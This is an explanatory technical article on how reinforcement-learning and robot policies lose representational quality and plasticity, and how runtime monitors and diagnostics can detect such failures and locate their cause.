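Further training can make a policy lose a good representation even if the world stays the same, especially in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the examples and the right answers usually stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine its data, so a car that has learned to stop at red lights rarely records what happens when it drives through one. The training targets also change. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the policy will collect from each state, and those predictions go out of date whenever the policy changes. A network that keeps training on changing targets can lose its plasticity, which is its ability to learn something new.

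Researchers first studied this erosion in value-based methods, which choose actions by their predicted reward. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) looked for it in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm designed to limit how far each update moves the policy.

### How PPO limits an update

PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, π_old, and then makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the network as it goes. For each recorded action, let r = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s) be the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and let A be its advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. PPO maximises the average of

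min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip replaces r with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose a car brakes at a red light with probability 0.5, the advantage is positive and ε is 0.2. Training raises the probability to 0.6, where r is 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so this example stops pushing the probability up, but nothing pulls it back down. Clipping therefore works only if training on other examples leaves this one more or less alone.

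### Measuring the decline

Moalla and colleagues took the features to be the activations of the last hidden layer and tracked three main measures of their health.

- Feature rank is the number of independent directions needed to account for more than 99% of the features' total squared size. If the squared sizes along four directions are 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two account for 99.5%, so the rank is 2.
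- A dead neuron gives the same output for every observation in a batch. For the common ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, that output is always zero.
- Capacity loss measures plasticity. The researchers take a saved copy of the network, train it for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialised network, and record the remaining error.

Researchers trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, testing each robot with two types of neuron. The inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons grew in every game and task. The policy's feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups. Extra passes over each batch made the decline happen sooner, and performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots.

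After a collapse, most neurons in the last hidden layer were dead, so the output depended only on the final layer's constants. The policy chose among its actions with the same, nearly equal probabilities in every state. Someone monitoring only the average randomness of its actions might have mistaken this for healthy exploration. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so a failing critic does not explain that case.

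### Why clipping stops working

Around the time of the collapse, many probability ratios went far beyond the limits that clipping was supposed to enforce. An update on state x changes the final layer's weights for an action in proportion to the features φ(x), so it changes that action's score in another state y in proportion to φ(x) · φ(y). If φ(x) and φ(y) are orthogonal, the score in y doesn't change. As rank falls, the features of different states become more aligned, and an update on one state changes the policy in the others.

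Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has only one working neuron. In an example with invented numbers, the neuron outputs 1 at a red light and 2 at a pedestrian crossing, and the car brakes with probability 0.5 at both. With ε at 0.2, updates from the crossing stop when its braking probability reaches 0.6. The probability at the light is then 0.55, so updates from the light continue until it also reaches 0.6. Because these updates change the same weights, they also raise the probability at the crossing to 0.69. If the neuron had output 10 at the crossing, that probability would have reached 0.98. If the two outputs had opposite signs, every update that made the car brake more at the light would have made it brake less at the crossing.

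In the experiments, the overshoot had no clear relation to the representation's rank while rank was high, but it grew when the representation became very poor, which on Atari meant a rank below ten. At about the same time, capacity loss rose sharply and successive batches improved the policy less and less. A dead ReLU neuron passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, which helps explain why the policy did not recover.

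### Holding the features in place

To slow the decline, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty called proximal feature optimisation (PFO). Let z(s) be the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons in state s. The penalty is the sum over the batch of

‖z(s) − z_old(s)‖²,

where z_old comes from the policy that collected the batch. It applies to the neurons' inputs rather than their outputs, because the outputs of dead neurons cannot pass on a learning signal.

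With PFO, rank rose, fewer neurons died, capacity loss fell and the probability ratios stayed closer to their limits. Performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix or NameThisGame across 15 runs of each game with varying numbers of passes. The penalty also slows the policy's overall rate of change, so these results don't prove that rank itself caused the collapse.

Letting the policy and the critic share all layers except their last helped in games with frequent rewards. But in Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's rank collapsed and, through the shared layers, the policy collapsed too. Hiding 90% of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there too. Resetting the optimiser's running averages after each batch also improved the features but did not reliably prevent collapse.

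All of these networks were fairly small and had no memory. They also had no normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range. Larger policies with normalisation layers might behave differently.

### Other routes to lost plasticity

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang et al., 2026) presents a theory for value-based methods that keep all their past experience. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the stored data. If the network already fits the rest, the learning signal from the new episode is also scaled by 1/k, or about 1% for the hundredth episode. The theorem isolates this effect only for the last step of an episode, because the targets at earlier steps also change. Sampling recent experience more often improved learning with three algorithms. PPO discards each batch after using it, so this mechanism cannot explain its collapse.

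Wu and colleagues also point out that random starting weights almost guarantee that a large enough network can adjust its output for each example separately. Reinforcement learning starts each round from the previous solution, which has no such guarantee. The network can therefore lose rank, although this argument does not show that it must.

Networks may lose plasticity even when their training data doesn't change. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that small language models lost plasticity while training on a fixed mixture of eight languages, though larger ones lost it later. In reinforcement learning, increasing a network's size can make the problem worse. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large, densely connected networks had more inactive neurons and vanishing learning signals,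 and that both problems were much smaller in large networks with most connections removed.

Feature rank is also an imperfect measure of a network's health. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of cooperating drones, a version of PPO had 40% to 45% inactive neurons but a feature rank of about 9 or 10, compared with 7 for the healthier method. The study attributes the extra rank to noise from the inactive neurons.

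### Rank loss in language models

Developers often finish training a language model with PPO or a similar reinforcement learning algorithm, so the same failure could occur in these models. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found a mild version of the feature overlap that makes clipping ineffective. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, the features of different texts had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. When features overlap like this, rewarding a token in one context also makes the same token more likely in others. Tomihari suggests this helps explain why models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. However, training also changes the features, which can counteract the effect, and some pairs of texts had similarities as low as 0.04.

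Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how rank changes over training, using a smoother definition. If pᵢ is the share of the features' variance along direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. In Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, effective rank rose during training on example answers and human preferences, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems than it had before this stage when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256, because it had become better at the solutions it already tended to produce and worse at finding unusual ones.

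A fall in rank does not necessarily mean the representations are damaged. Li and colleagues also saw rank fall during ordinary pretraining, while the models got better at answering factual questions. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

They also found that removing the ten largest directions from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 barely affected its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test (97.0% before and 96.6% after). Keeping only those ten cut its accuracy to 15.5%. A rank that ignores the last 1% of variance could therefore overlook directions that matter.

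Other studies measure the damage differently. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that models trained with GRPO-style algorithms, close relatives of PPO, can collapse late in training. Prompts designed to elicit different ways of reasoning worked less and less well. This behavioural evidence doesn't show whether the model has lost those strategies or can no longer access them. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), inactive neurons accumulated in two 3-billion-parameter models that trained repeatedly on the same data, and periodic resets reversed the trend.

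Changes in a model's weights don't reliably show how its activations have changed. *GRRR* (2026) found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged. But a matrix can rotate while keeping its singular values, so that the same inputs produce activations with a different rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) traces most of the gain in reasoning to a single direction of change in each weight matrix, but the activations may still use more than one direction. Reinforcement learning may change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, since *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved internal structures further from the original model.

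None of this evidence shows a large language model going through the full PPO sequence, in which a loss of rank makes clipping ineffective and the policy cannot recover.

### Keeping the reward but losing the memory

A policy can also stop using what it remembers without any drop in reward. Suppose a car passes a sign that tells it which way to turn at a later junction, and the junction looks the same in either case. In *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, Galozy measures how much such a memory affects the action. The behavioural distance is

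d = Σ |π(a | o, h₀) − π(a | o, h₁)|, summed over all actions a,

where o is the view at the junction and h₀ and h₁ are the internal states after the two signs. If the car turns left with probability 0.95 after one sign and 0.05 after the other, d is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A car that ignores the sign has a distance of 0, and the maximum is 2.

A small distance limits how well the policy can do in its worse case. Let V be the best possible return and let Δ be the minimum cost of a wrong turn. Galozy proves that if the two signs call for different actions, the return under the least favourable mix of signs is at most

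V − (Δ/2)(1 − d).

With V = 10, Δ = 8 and d = 0.4, the limit is 10 − 4 × 0.6 = 7.6. But if d is 1 or more, the formula allows a return of V or higher, so it sets no limit.

Replacing d with d/2 in the formula tightens the bound and lowers the limit in the example to 6.8. This works because probabilities add up to 1, so any probability one action loses must go to others, and no single action's probability can differ by more than d/2 between the two cases. A car that turns the right way 60% of the time after either sign has a distance of 0.4 and a return of exactly 6.8 if each wrong turn lowers the return by 8, so no lower limit would be correct.

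### When the common case crowds out the rare one

Suppose 98% of training drives now have the sign for "left". Turning left more often regardless of the sign improves performance on these drives and also reduces d. Training on the other drives has the opposite effect, but they are too rare to have much influence.

Galozy gives a condition under which the distance must shrink. Let δ be the share of the rare case. Let k be the least strength with which the common case's gradient pushes in the direction that reduces d fastest, and let L be the greatest possible length of the rare case's gradient. A small enough step of gradient ascent then reduces d whenever

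δ < k / (k + L).

If k is 1 and L is 9, the condition holds when the rare case makes up less than 10% of training. If the rare case makes up 2% of training, the condition holds when L is less than 49 times k. The result applies only if the common case pushes towards a smaller distance, and the distance might shrink even when the condition fails.

To observe this, Galozy built a task in which a recurrent network receives one bit, responds to a series of distracting bits and then has to report the first bit. He trained the network with both values equally common until d was above 1.90, then continued training with one value more common. The table gives averages over ten runs for each share of the more common value.

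| Share of the common value | Behavioural distance | Distance between memory states |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 | 2.81 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 2.71 |
| 90% | 1.85 | 2.58 |
| 95% | 1.74 | 2.44 |
| 96.5% | 1.52 | 2.13 |
| 98% | 1.37 | 2.05 |

At 98%, return stayed close to the best possible on the training mix but fell when the rare value became the common one. The second phase of training also used smaller rewards, but this cannot explain the loss by itself, because networks trained at 60% had the same rewards and kept a distance of 1.94.

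The original bound does not limit accuracy at a distance of 1.37, but the tighter one implies that the probabilities of a correct answer in the two cases add up to at most about 1.69. If the network still gets the common value right almost every time, it gets the rare value right at most about 69% of the time. The two memory states remained well apart, so the network had probably weakened its memory rather than erased it, although Galozy did not edit the memory to test this.

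Networks with 32, 64 and 128 units ended with similar distances, between 1.27 and 1.42, and results varied more from run to run in the larger ones. However, the task is tiny, with only five numbers in each observation and one bit to remember. Training may favor preserving a memory more strongly in a robot or a language model, where other tasks may require the same information.

Averaging policies can remove the dependence without further training. If one car follows the signs and another does the opposite, a policy that picks one of the two cars' policies at random for each drive turns left half the time after either sign, so its distance is 0.

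### What robot training does to visual knowledge

Most vision-language-action models begin as vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text. Engineers then fine-tune them on robot demonstrations. *FiberTune* (2026) points out that this fine-tuning provides no target for visual details that don't alter the action. A robot trained only to move cups can forget what traffic signs mean without any increase in its training error.

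*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model behind it. In two-dimensional plots, the activations for "cup", "bottle" and "knife" formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped in OpenVLA. OpenVLA's attention was also less focused on the relevant object. Such plots can suggest a problem but do not measure its size.

In a more direct test, a simulated robot faced boards with different pictures. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that matched an instruction, while Prismatic had to say whether that board was visible and where it was.

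| Picture on the board | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Weather symbol | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |

The two models did different tasks, so some of the gap could come from OpenVLA having to act. But OpenVLA matched Prismatic on colour, which is evidence against a general problem with placing the carrot. Colour is also the property that robot demonstrations are most likely to exercise. The possible answers to the question were left, centre and right. If that means there were three boards, OpenVLA did no better than chance on five of the eight kinds of picture.

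The loss was much smaller when measured with linear probes. Probes for 100 kinds of object scored 79.9% on OpenVLA's visual features before fine-tuning on a new set of tasks and 77.5% afterwards. This comparison covers only the last stage of training, since OpenVLA had already learned from robot data. Much of the visual information may therefore remain readable from the features even when the robot cannot connect it to an instruction.

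### Aligning features to a teacher

Freezing the visual encoder protects its features but can sharply reduce the policy's success. When Kachaev and colleagues froze the encoder, success fell to between 1% and 5% in every test. In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), freezing the encoder of a different model reduced success by 40%. Some change in the features is therefore useful adaptation.

Instead, Kachaev and colleagues let the features change but kept them similar to those of a teacher, a separate vision network with fixed weights. They added to the training loss

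−λ · average of cos(P(hⱼ), zⱼ),

where hⱼ is the policy's activation for patch j of the image, zⱼ is the teacher's, and P converts one format to the other. Keeping P fixed worked best. The researchers think that a trainable P learns to imitate the teacher by itself, leaving the policy's features much as they were.

With the best teacher, average success rose from 53% to 61% with unfamiliar objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% with visual changes, and from 33% to 39% with changed positions. Alignment helped little with most of the forgotten symbols, as the table shows. Aligning the middle layers of the language model worked better than aligning the visual encoder, which suggests that most of the damage occurs where the model combines images with text.

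The best teacher was an outside network, so this does not show that aligning features to the original model helps. OpenVLA's own encoder combines versions of two networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so they were the closest to an original teacher in these tests. DINOv2 raised the three averages by about 3 or 4 points, and SigLIP hardly changed them.

Alignment with a teacher network can also make a policy less robust. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 simulated tasks with 11 widely used vision networks as teachers. None of the teachers raised its success in familiar conditions by more than one point. When the researchers changed textures and lighting and added distracting objects, all 11 lowered its success, by 10 to 39 points. One teacher gave an early lead of about 5 points, but this disappeared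 with further training. Most failures of the policy trained with that teacher involved misplacing the gripper.

### Which teachers help

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a useful teacher places two situations close together when they call for similar movements. For each moment in a set of demonstrations, they find the ten most similar moments according to the teacher's features and compare the movements that followed. The score is

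1 − (average difference from those ten) / (average difference from random moments),

calculated within each task and then averaged. If the movements after similar moments differ by 0.4 on average and those after random moments differ by 1, the score is 0.6. The next table compares teachers with the models they were meant to improve, before fine-tuning. Success is the average over familiar and changed conditions.

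| Model and its score | Teacher and its score | Success without teacher | Success with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, 0.31 | DINOv2, 0.51 | 17.5% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 0.31 | DA3, 0.34 | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| SmolVLA, 0.46 | DINOv2, 0.51 | 31.6% | 35.9% |
| SmolVLA, 0.46 | VGGT, 0.41 | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| π0, 0.52 | DINOv2, 0.51 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| π0, 0.52 | VGGT, 0.41 | 46.6% | 41.7% |
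| π0.5, 0.54 | VGGT, 0.41 | 71.1% | 65.8% |

The rule fits most of these cases and could explain why alignment helped OpenVLA but harmed π0.5. The exception is SmolVLA with VGGT, which improved slightly despite the teacher's lower score, but a gain of 1.4 points over 1,600 episodes could easily be chance. The score predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. For example, DINOv2 scored almost the same as π0, yet harmed it about as much as VGGT did.

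Across 14 teachers, the score correlated at 0.87 with π0.5's success under changed conditions. Three of the 14 were added for comparison: an untrained network, a fine-tuned π0, and a π0.5 trained on the changed conditions. Success ranged from 7% to 83% across all 14 teachers but only from about 19% to 48% across the other 11, so the extreme cases may account for much of the correlation. The only teacher that improved π0.5 was the one trained on the changed conditions, and an ordinary user would not have that training data.

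Neither study used a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The score suggests that such a copy would do little to improve control, because a model's own score can rise during fine-tuning. SmolVLA's score rose from 0.46 to 0.56 within 5,000 steps, so its original features would soon have been less useful for guiding movement than its updated ones. But the score covers only the demonstrated tasks. A frozen copy might still preserve the model's knowledge of traffic signs, and retesting the robot with the picture boards would show whether it does.

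## Detecting an unstable representation in operation and locating the fault

Researchers run the tests described so far with labelled data and repeated trials. A car on the road at dusk has neither, because nobody tells it what colour the light really is. A monitor running alongside the policy has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, mainly these four:

- Distance: the activations are far from those recorded in training.
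- Disagreement: several models, or several samples from one model, give different answers.
- Resemblance to failure: a classifier trained on past successes and failures rates the current activations as closer to the failures.
- Surprise: the observation differs from what the agent predicted.

A common measure of distance, the Mahalanobis distance, counts each direction in units of its normal spread. If the training activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, it is

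D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Measuring distance from the training average can miss a fading signal. If half of the training frames show a red light and have a "red" reading near 1, while the other half have a reading near 0, the average is about 0.5. When the reading for a red light drops to 0.5 at dusk, it matches the average and appears normal. Measuring the distance to the nearest individual training frames would reveal the problem, because none of them has a reading near 0.5.

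Distance from the training data can also trigger false alarms, because a robot may succeed in an unfamiliar situation. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) points this out and adds that inconsistent planning can cause a failure even when nothing looks unusual. Its detector therefore combines the distance of the policy's last-layer features from the training data with a test of whether successive plans disagree where they overlap in time.

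### Surprise in agents that predict their next observation

An agent with a world model can compare each observation with its own prediction. In DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind, the internal state consists of a memory m of the run so far and a summary z of the current situation. Before the observation o arrives, the agent computes the expected probabilities p(z | m). Afterwards it computes the revised probabilities q(z | m, o). Surprise is the divergence between them:

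KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(z)].

Suppose the car gives "red" a probability of 90% before the next camera frame. If the frame raises this to 95%, the surprise is about 0.02. If glare on the lens lowers it to 5%, the surprise is about 2. But a light that had turned green would cause the same surprise, so surprise alone can't distinguish a faulty camera from a change in the world.

One also has to decide how much surprise is too much. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoided a hand-set threshold by having the agent recompute its state with an empty memory, m₀. They treat an observation as normal if

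KL[q(z | m, o) ‖ p(z | m)] ≤ KL[q(z | m, o) ‖ p(z | m₀)] − KL[q(z | m, o) ‖ q(z | m₀, o)].

The left side is the ordinary surprise. The first term on the right measures how far the revised state is from a guess made with neither memory nor image, and the second measures how far it is from a state based on the image alone. The right side is large when the image by itself explains most of the revised state. With invented numbers, a normal frame might give 0.2 ≤ 5 − 1. After a change in the world, the surprise might rise to 3, and the second term might rise to 4 because the image alone misleads the agent. The inequality 3 ≤ 5 − 4 is false, so the agent flags the frame.

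Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this on agents that met sudden changes, such as lava in a grid world and invisible cars in the Atari road-crossing game Freeway. They report an advantage over RIQN, which compares the predictions of an ensemble of models with the actual observation and needs its threshold and drift settings tuned for each environment. Their test has no such settings, but it depends on a well-trained world model, so it flags everything as new early in training.

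### Ignoring the sensors that cause surprise

Surprise can also help an agent choose which inputs to rely on. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car several sensors and had it act on the subset that caused the least surprise. Seven sensors have 127 possible subsets, so they used a faster procedure that ranks sensors by surprise. Driving scores with this procedure were usually close to those from trying every subset. Missing sensors also cause surprise, so they trained the agent with random sensors switched off as well.

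The driving tests used CARLA, an open-source simulator, with seven inputs that included a forward camera, a laser scanner and several overhead maps. The car had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road while up to five inputs failed through random noise, glare, jitter or delay. The researchers compared their method with three others:

- the same agent with ordinary training
- an agent trained on images with added random noise
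- an agent trained with missing sensors but with no way to choose which ones to ignore.

The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below as failures accumulated. The surprise-based agent generally scored highest, with only mild losses after several failures. On random noise, it roughly matched the noise-trained agent without having trained on that noise. All the agents did worse with delayed images, which may be harder to reject because they look normal.

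The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes a test in which the car met an unfamiliar event and had to respond cautiously, for example by pulling over. The car failed 63.29% of the time without the method and 7.69% with it. The second figure is equivalent to one failure in 13, so the sample may have been small.

At least one sensor always stayed intact in the main tests, so they don't show what happens when fog degrades all of them. The selection rule also favours sensors that provide little information. A sensor that provided none would cause no surprise, because it would leave the expected state unchanged. A camera that detected a child running into the road would cause a great deal of surprise, so the rule might discard it. Designers can reduce this risk by marking certain sensors as required, but the agent must then use those sensors even when they fail.

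An agent with only one sensor can't switch to another, so Zollicoffer and colleagues instead measure how badly the world model reconstructs the current image without using its memory. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent tries to clean the image, and if that fails, it ignores the image and acts on its predicted state. For example, if the normal error averages 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the threshold would be 0.040. In the four-lane task, this method scored higher than a standard image filter and a world model designed to suppress noise. Corrupting more frames harmed all the methods more than corrupting frames more severely.

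They also tested the idea on Cosmos, a model that generates video, by corrupting 75% of an input clip of a robot pouring a drink. Rejecting bad frames raised the generated video's average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. The gain was largest for jitter (0.719 to 0.812) and smallest for blocked regions of the image (0.787 to 0.810). These scores measure video quality, so they are not evidence that a robot would act better.

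### Detectors trained on past failures

Most vision-language-action models don't predict their next observation, so they produce no prediction error to monitor. Researchers instead train detectors on the models' internal features. *SAFE* (2025) records a policy's final-layer features during successful and failed episodes, then trains a small network to score how likely the current episode is to fail. The training labels show whether each episode failed, but not when it went wrong.

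*SAFE* compares several detectors by AUC on familiar tasks and on tasks left out of their training, averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark. The trained detector, which reads features, fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.78 on new ones. Another feature-based detector, which compares the Mahalanobis distance to past successes with the distance to past failures, fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Disagreement among ten sampled actions scored lower on familiar tasks, at 0.71, but scored the same on new ones.

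These AUCs use the highest failure score in the whole episode, so a detector gets credit for detecting a dropped cup even after it has hit the floor. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. They also train their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed episode before the failure, so that it learns the warning signs.

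The next table gives the percentage area under their curve of early detections against false alarms, up to a false-alarm rate of 40%. If episodes were equally long, a detector whose alarms were unrelated to the outcome would score at most 20%.

| Detector | LIBERO-10 with π0.5, familiar tasks | LIBERO-10 with π0.5, new tasks | LIBERO-X, familiar skills | LIBERO-X, new skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
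|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 75.1 | 47.9 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| SAFE (recurrent version) | 75.5 | 34.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.7 | 40.2 | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 33.8 | 36.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 | – | – |

All three detectors that read features got much worse on new tasks. On the real robot, even the best scored only slightly above 20. VLA-TuG did not always score highest. With another policy, GR00T N1.7, SAFE scored 51.2 on new LIBERO-10 tasks and VLA-TuG scored 47.4. A language model labeled the failure times from the videos, so some of the labels may be wrong.

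A detector can also fail when the task is familiar but the conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE with clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. Adding disturbed episodes to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its AUC from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on a real robot, and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These values are lower than those in the original SAFE paper partly because they cover only nine alarm thresholds. A detector that flags every episode as a failure scores 0 on this measure.

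On the real robot with π0, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41 and the improved version 0.54, but flagging every episode would have scored 0.73 because most episodes failed. With π0-FAST, the improved version scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for flagging every episode. A detector may add little when a policy usually fails, since users already have reason not to use that policy.

### Setting the alarm threshold

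Conformal calibration is a common way to set the failure score at which the robot stops. Suppose an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs, and these scores are 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 0.76. To allow false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs, the engineer sets the threshold at the 18th-lowest value, 0.72.

A new successful run causes a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds 0.72, which would put it among the top two of the 20 runs. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new run has a 2 in 20 chance of being in the top two. This holds however poor the detector is and however its scores are distributed. SAFE uses a version whose threshold varies during an episode.

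Exchangeability is lost when conditions shift. If a new kitchen lamp raised every score by 0.2, any successful run that would normally have peaked above 0.52 would set off the alarm. Six of the 19 calibration runs peaked above 0.52, so the false-alarm rate would be about 32% instead of 10%. If the lamp lowered the scores instead, false alarms would become rarer but the detector would miss more failures. The standard guarantee doesn't cover missed failures even when conditions stay the same, because the engineer calibrated the detector only on successful runs.

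Even without a shift, the 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of runs that the engineer might have collected. With 19 runs, the true rate exceeds 10% for about 42% of such sets. In Podolinsky and colleagues' work, a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks, which is roughly what an average guarantee permits. On new tasks, it met the target in at most 21% of experiments, which is much stronger evidence that the shift does harm.

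Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter procedure, which aims to choose a threshold that meets both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection with 90% confidence. If no threshold qualifies, it returns none. On familiar tasks, the thresholds met both targets in every experiment that produced one. On new tasks, they met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those experiments and the detection target in 57% to 90%. The comparison with standard calibration is not entirely fair, because the stricter procedure returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, and these may have been the hardest.

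How likely an alarm is to be right also depends on how often the policy fails. If a detector catches 60% of failures and raises false alarms in 20% of successful runs, its alarms are right 75% of the time when the policy fails in half its runs, but only 25% of the time when it fails in a tenth of them. A shift usually changes the failure rate as well as the scores, so an operator can't assume that alarms will be right as often under new conditions.

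### Confident mistakes that raise no alarm

A detector that reads the policy's activations depends on the representation it is supposed to check. If a driving policy represents a faint red light as a red shop sign, its activations may closely resemble those from an ordinary street with a shop. A detector that measures distance from the training data or similarity to past failures would then miss the error. Comparing several models may not reveal it either, because models trained on the same drives may make the same error. If the policy already represented the light as a sign from further away, the next frame will match its prediction, so a check for prediction error will also miss the fault.

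KataGo's confidence stayed high through most of the games it lost, which shows how long such a mistake can last. A world model can similarly misrepresent the current scene. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes an encoder that replaces unfamiliar scenes with the nearest familiar ones. Given a new maze, for example, it may represent the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. The agent's later predictions can then be consistent with one another and still wrong.

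Low surprise may be a symptom of failure. A representation that never changed, like the reading stuck on "red", would cause no surprise. In *VPFlow* (2026), a study of planning with learned models, one agent's prediction error fell to nearly zero because its encoder had learned a representation that was trivial to predict, and the agent never reached its goal.

Comparing the reconstructed scene with the raw camera image might catch the wrong maze, because the walls fill much of the picture. It would be less useful for a traffic light, since a light measuring 10 by 10 pixels covers only 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image. Even if the reconstruction got all of those pixels completely wrong, the average error would rise by only 0.002. In the earlier example, that is half a standard deviation, and the threshold is five.

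Another option is a monitor that doesn't share the policy's representation, such as a separate vision-language model watching the robot. This takes more compute to run and is not necessarily more accurate. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj et al., 2026) found that probes of π0.5's activations matched or beat such monitors at detecting failed tasks. But the earlier study of progress in π0.5 found a probe whose reading hardly changed when the instruction named a different object. A monitor with that flaw could report steady progress while the arm moved the wrong object. An outside monitor also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make them at the same time as the policy.

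### Which part of the agent is at fault

An alarm shows that something may be wrong but not where. In an agent that plans with a world model, the encoder may represent the scene incorrectly, the model may mispredict the effect of an action, or the planner may choose a bad action despite correct predictions. Hansen and Wang suggest ways to tell the first two faults apart. If the reconstruction of the current image is already wrong before the model predicts anything, the fault lies in the encoder or in the decoder that draws the image. If shuffling the actions hardly changes the prediction error, the model is not using the actions.

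A third check repeats a prediction with different random noise and measures how far the results spread. Where the spread is large, longer predictions are likely to drift from reality. Scenes with a lot of movement increase the spread even when nothing is wrong, so Hansen and Wang divide it by the amount of movement. They attribute all three faults to gaps in the training data. *MEND* (2026) adds that a small part of the internal state often accounts for a disproportionate share of the prediction error, so a correction may not need to replace the whole state.

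The planner can fail even when the representation is usable. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang (2026) studied agents that plan H steps ahead, carry out only the first K steps and then plan again. The usual score measures how close the predicted internal state is to the goal after all H steps. If H is 10 and K is 3, the agent may keep choosing plans that would reach the goal at step 10 without getting closer in the three steps it carries out. Scoring the predicted state at step K fixed this in two standard tasks, and adding up the scores along the way helped in a broader set.

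Neither change was enough in a task where distance to the goal was misleading because the agent first had to move away from the goal to reach a distant door. The best planner that used a single score of this kind succeeded in 26.5% of trials. A planner that chose intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to reach each one succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Someone who saw only the 26.5% might have retrained the encoder unnecessarily.

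Vesessook and Yang also found that retrieving the nearest recorded example was a strong alternative, so the recorded routes may account for much of the success. The higher figures therefore do not prove that the world model's predictions were good.

A world model can be at fault even when its average prediction score is good. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that a planner searches for actions with a low predicted cost, so it tends to find those where the model's errors make the result look better than it is. Such errors may be rare in the recorded data used to measure accuracy. One can test for them by comparing predicted and actual outcomes on the plans the agent chooses.

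### Which mistakes caused the failure

A world model makes many errors over a long run, and most of them do no harm. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, identify the harmful ones by replaying a failed run. At selected steps, they replace what really happened with what the world model would have produced, then let the policy continue and measure how much of the lost score it recovers.

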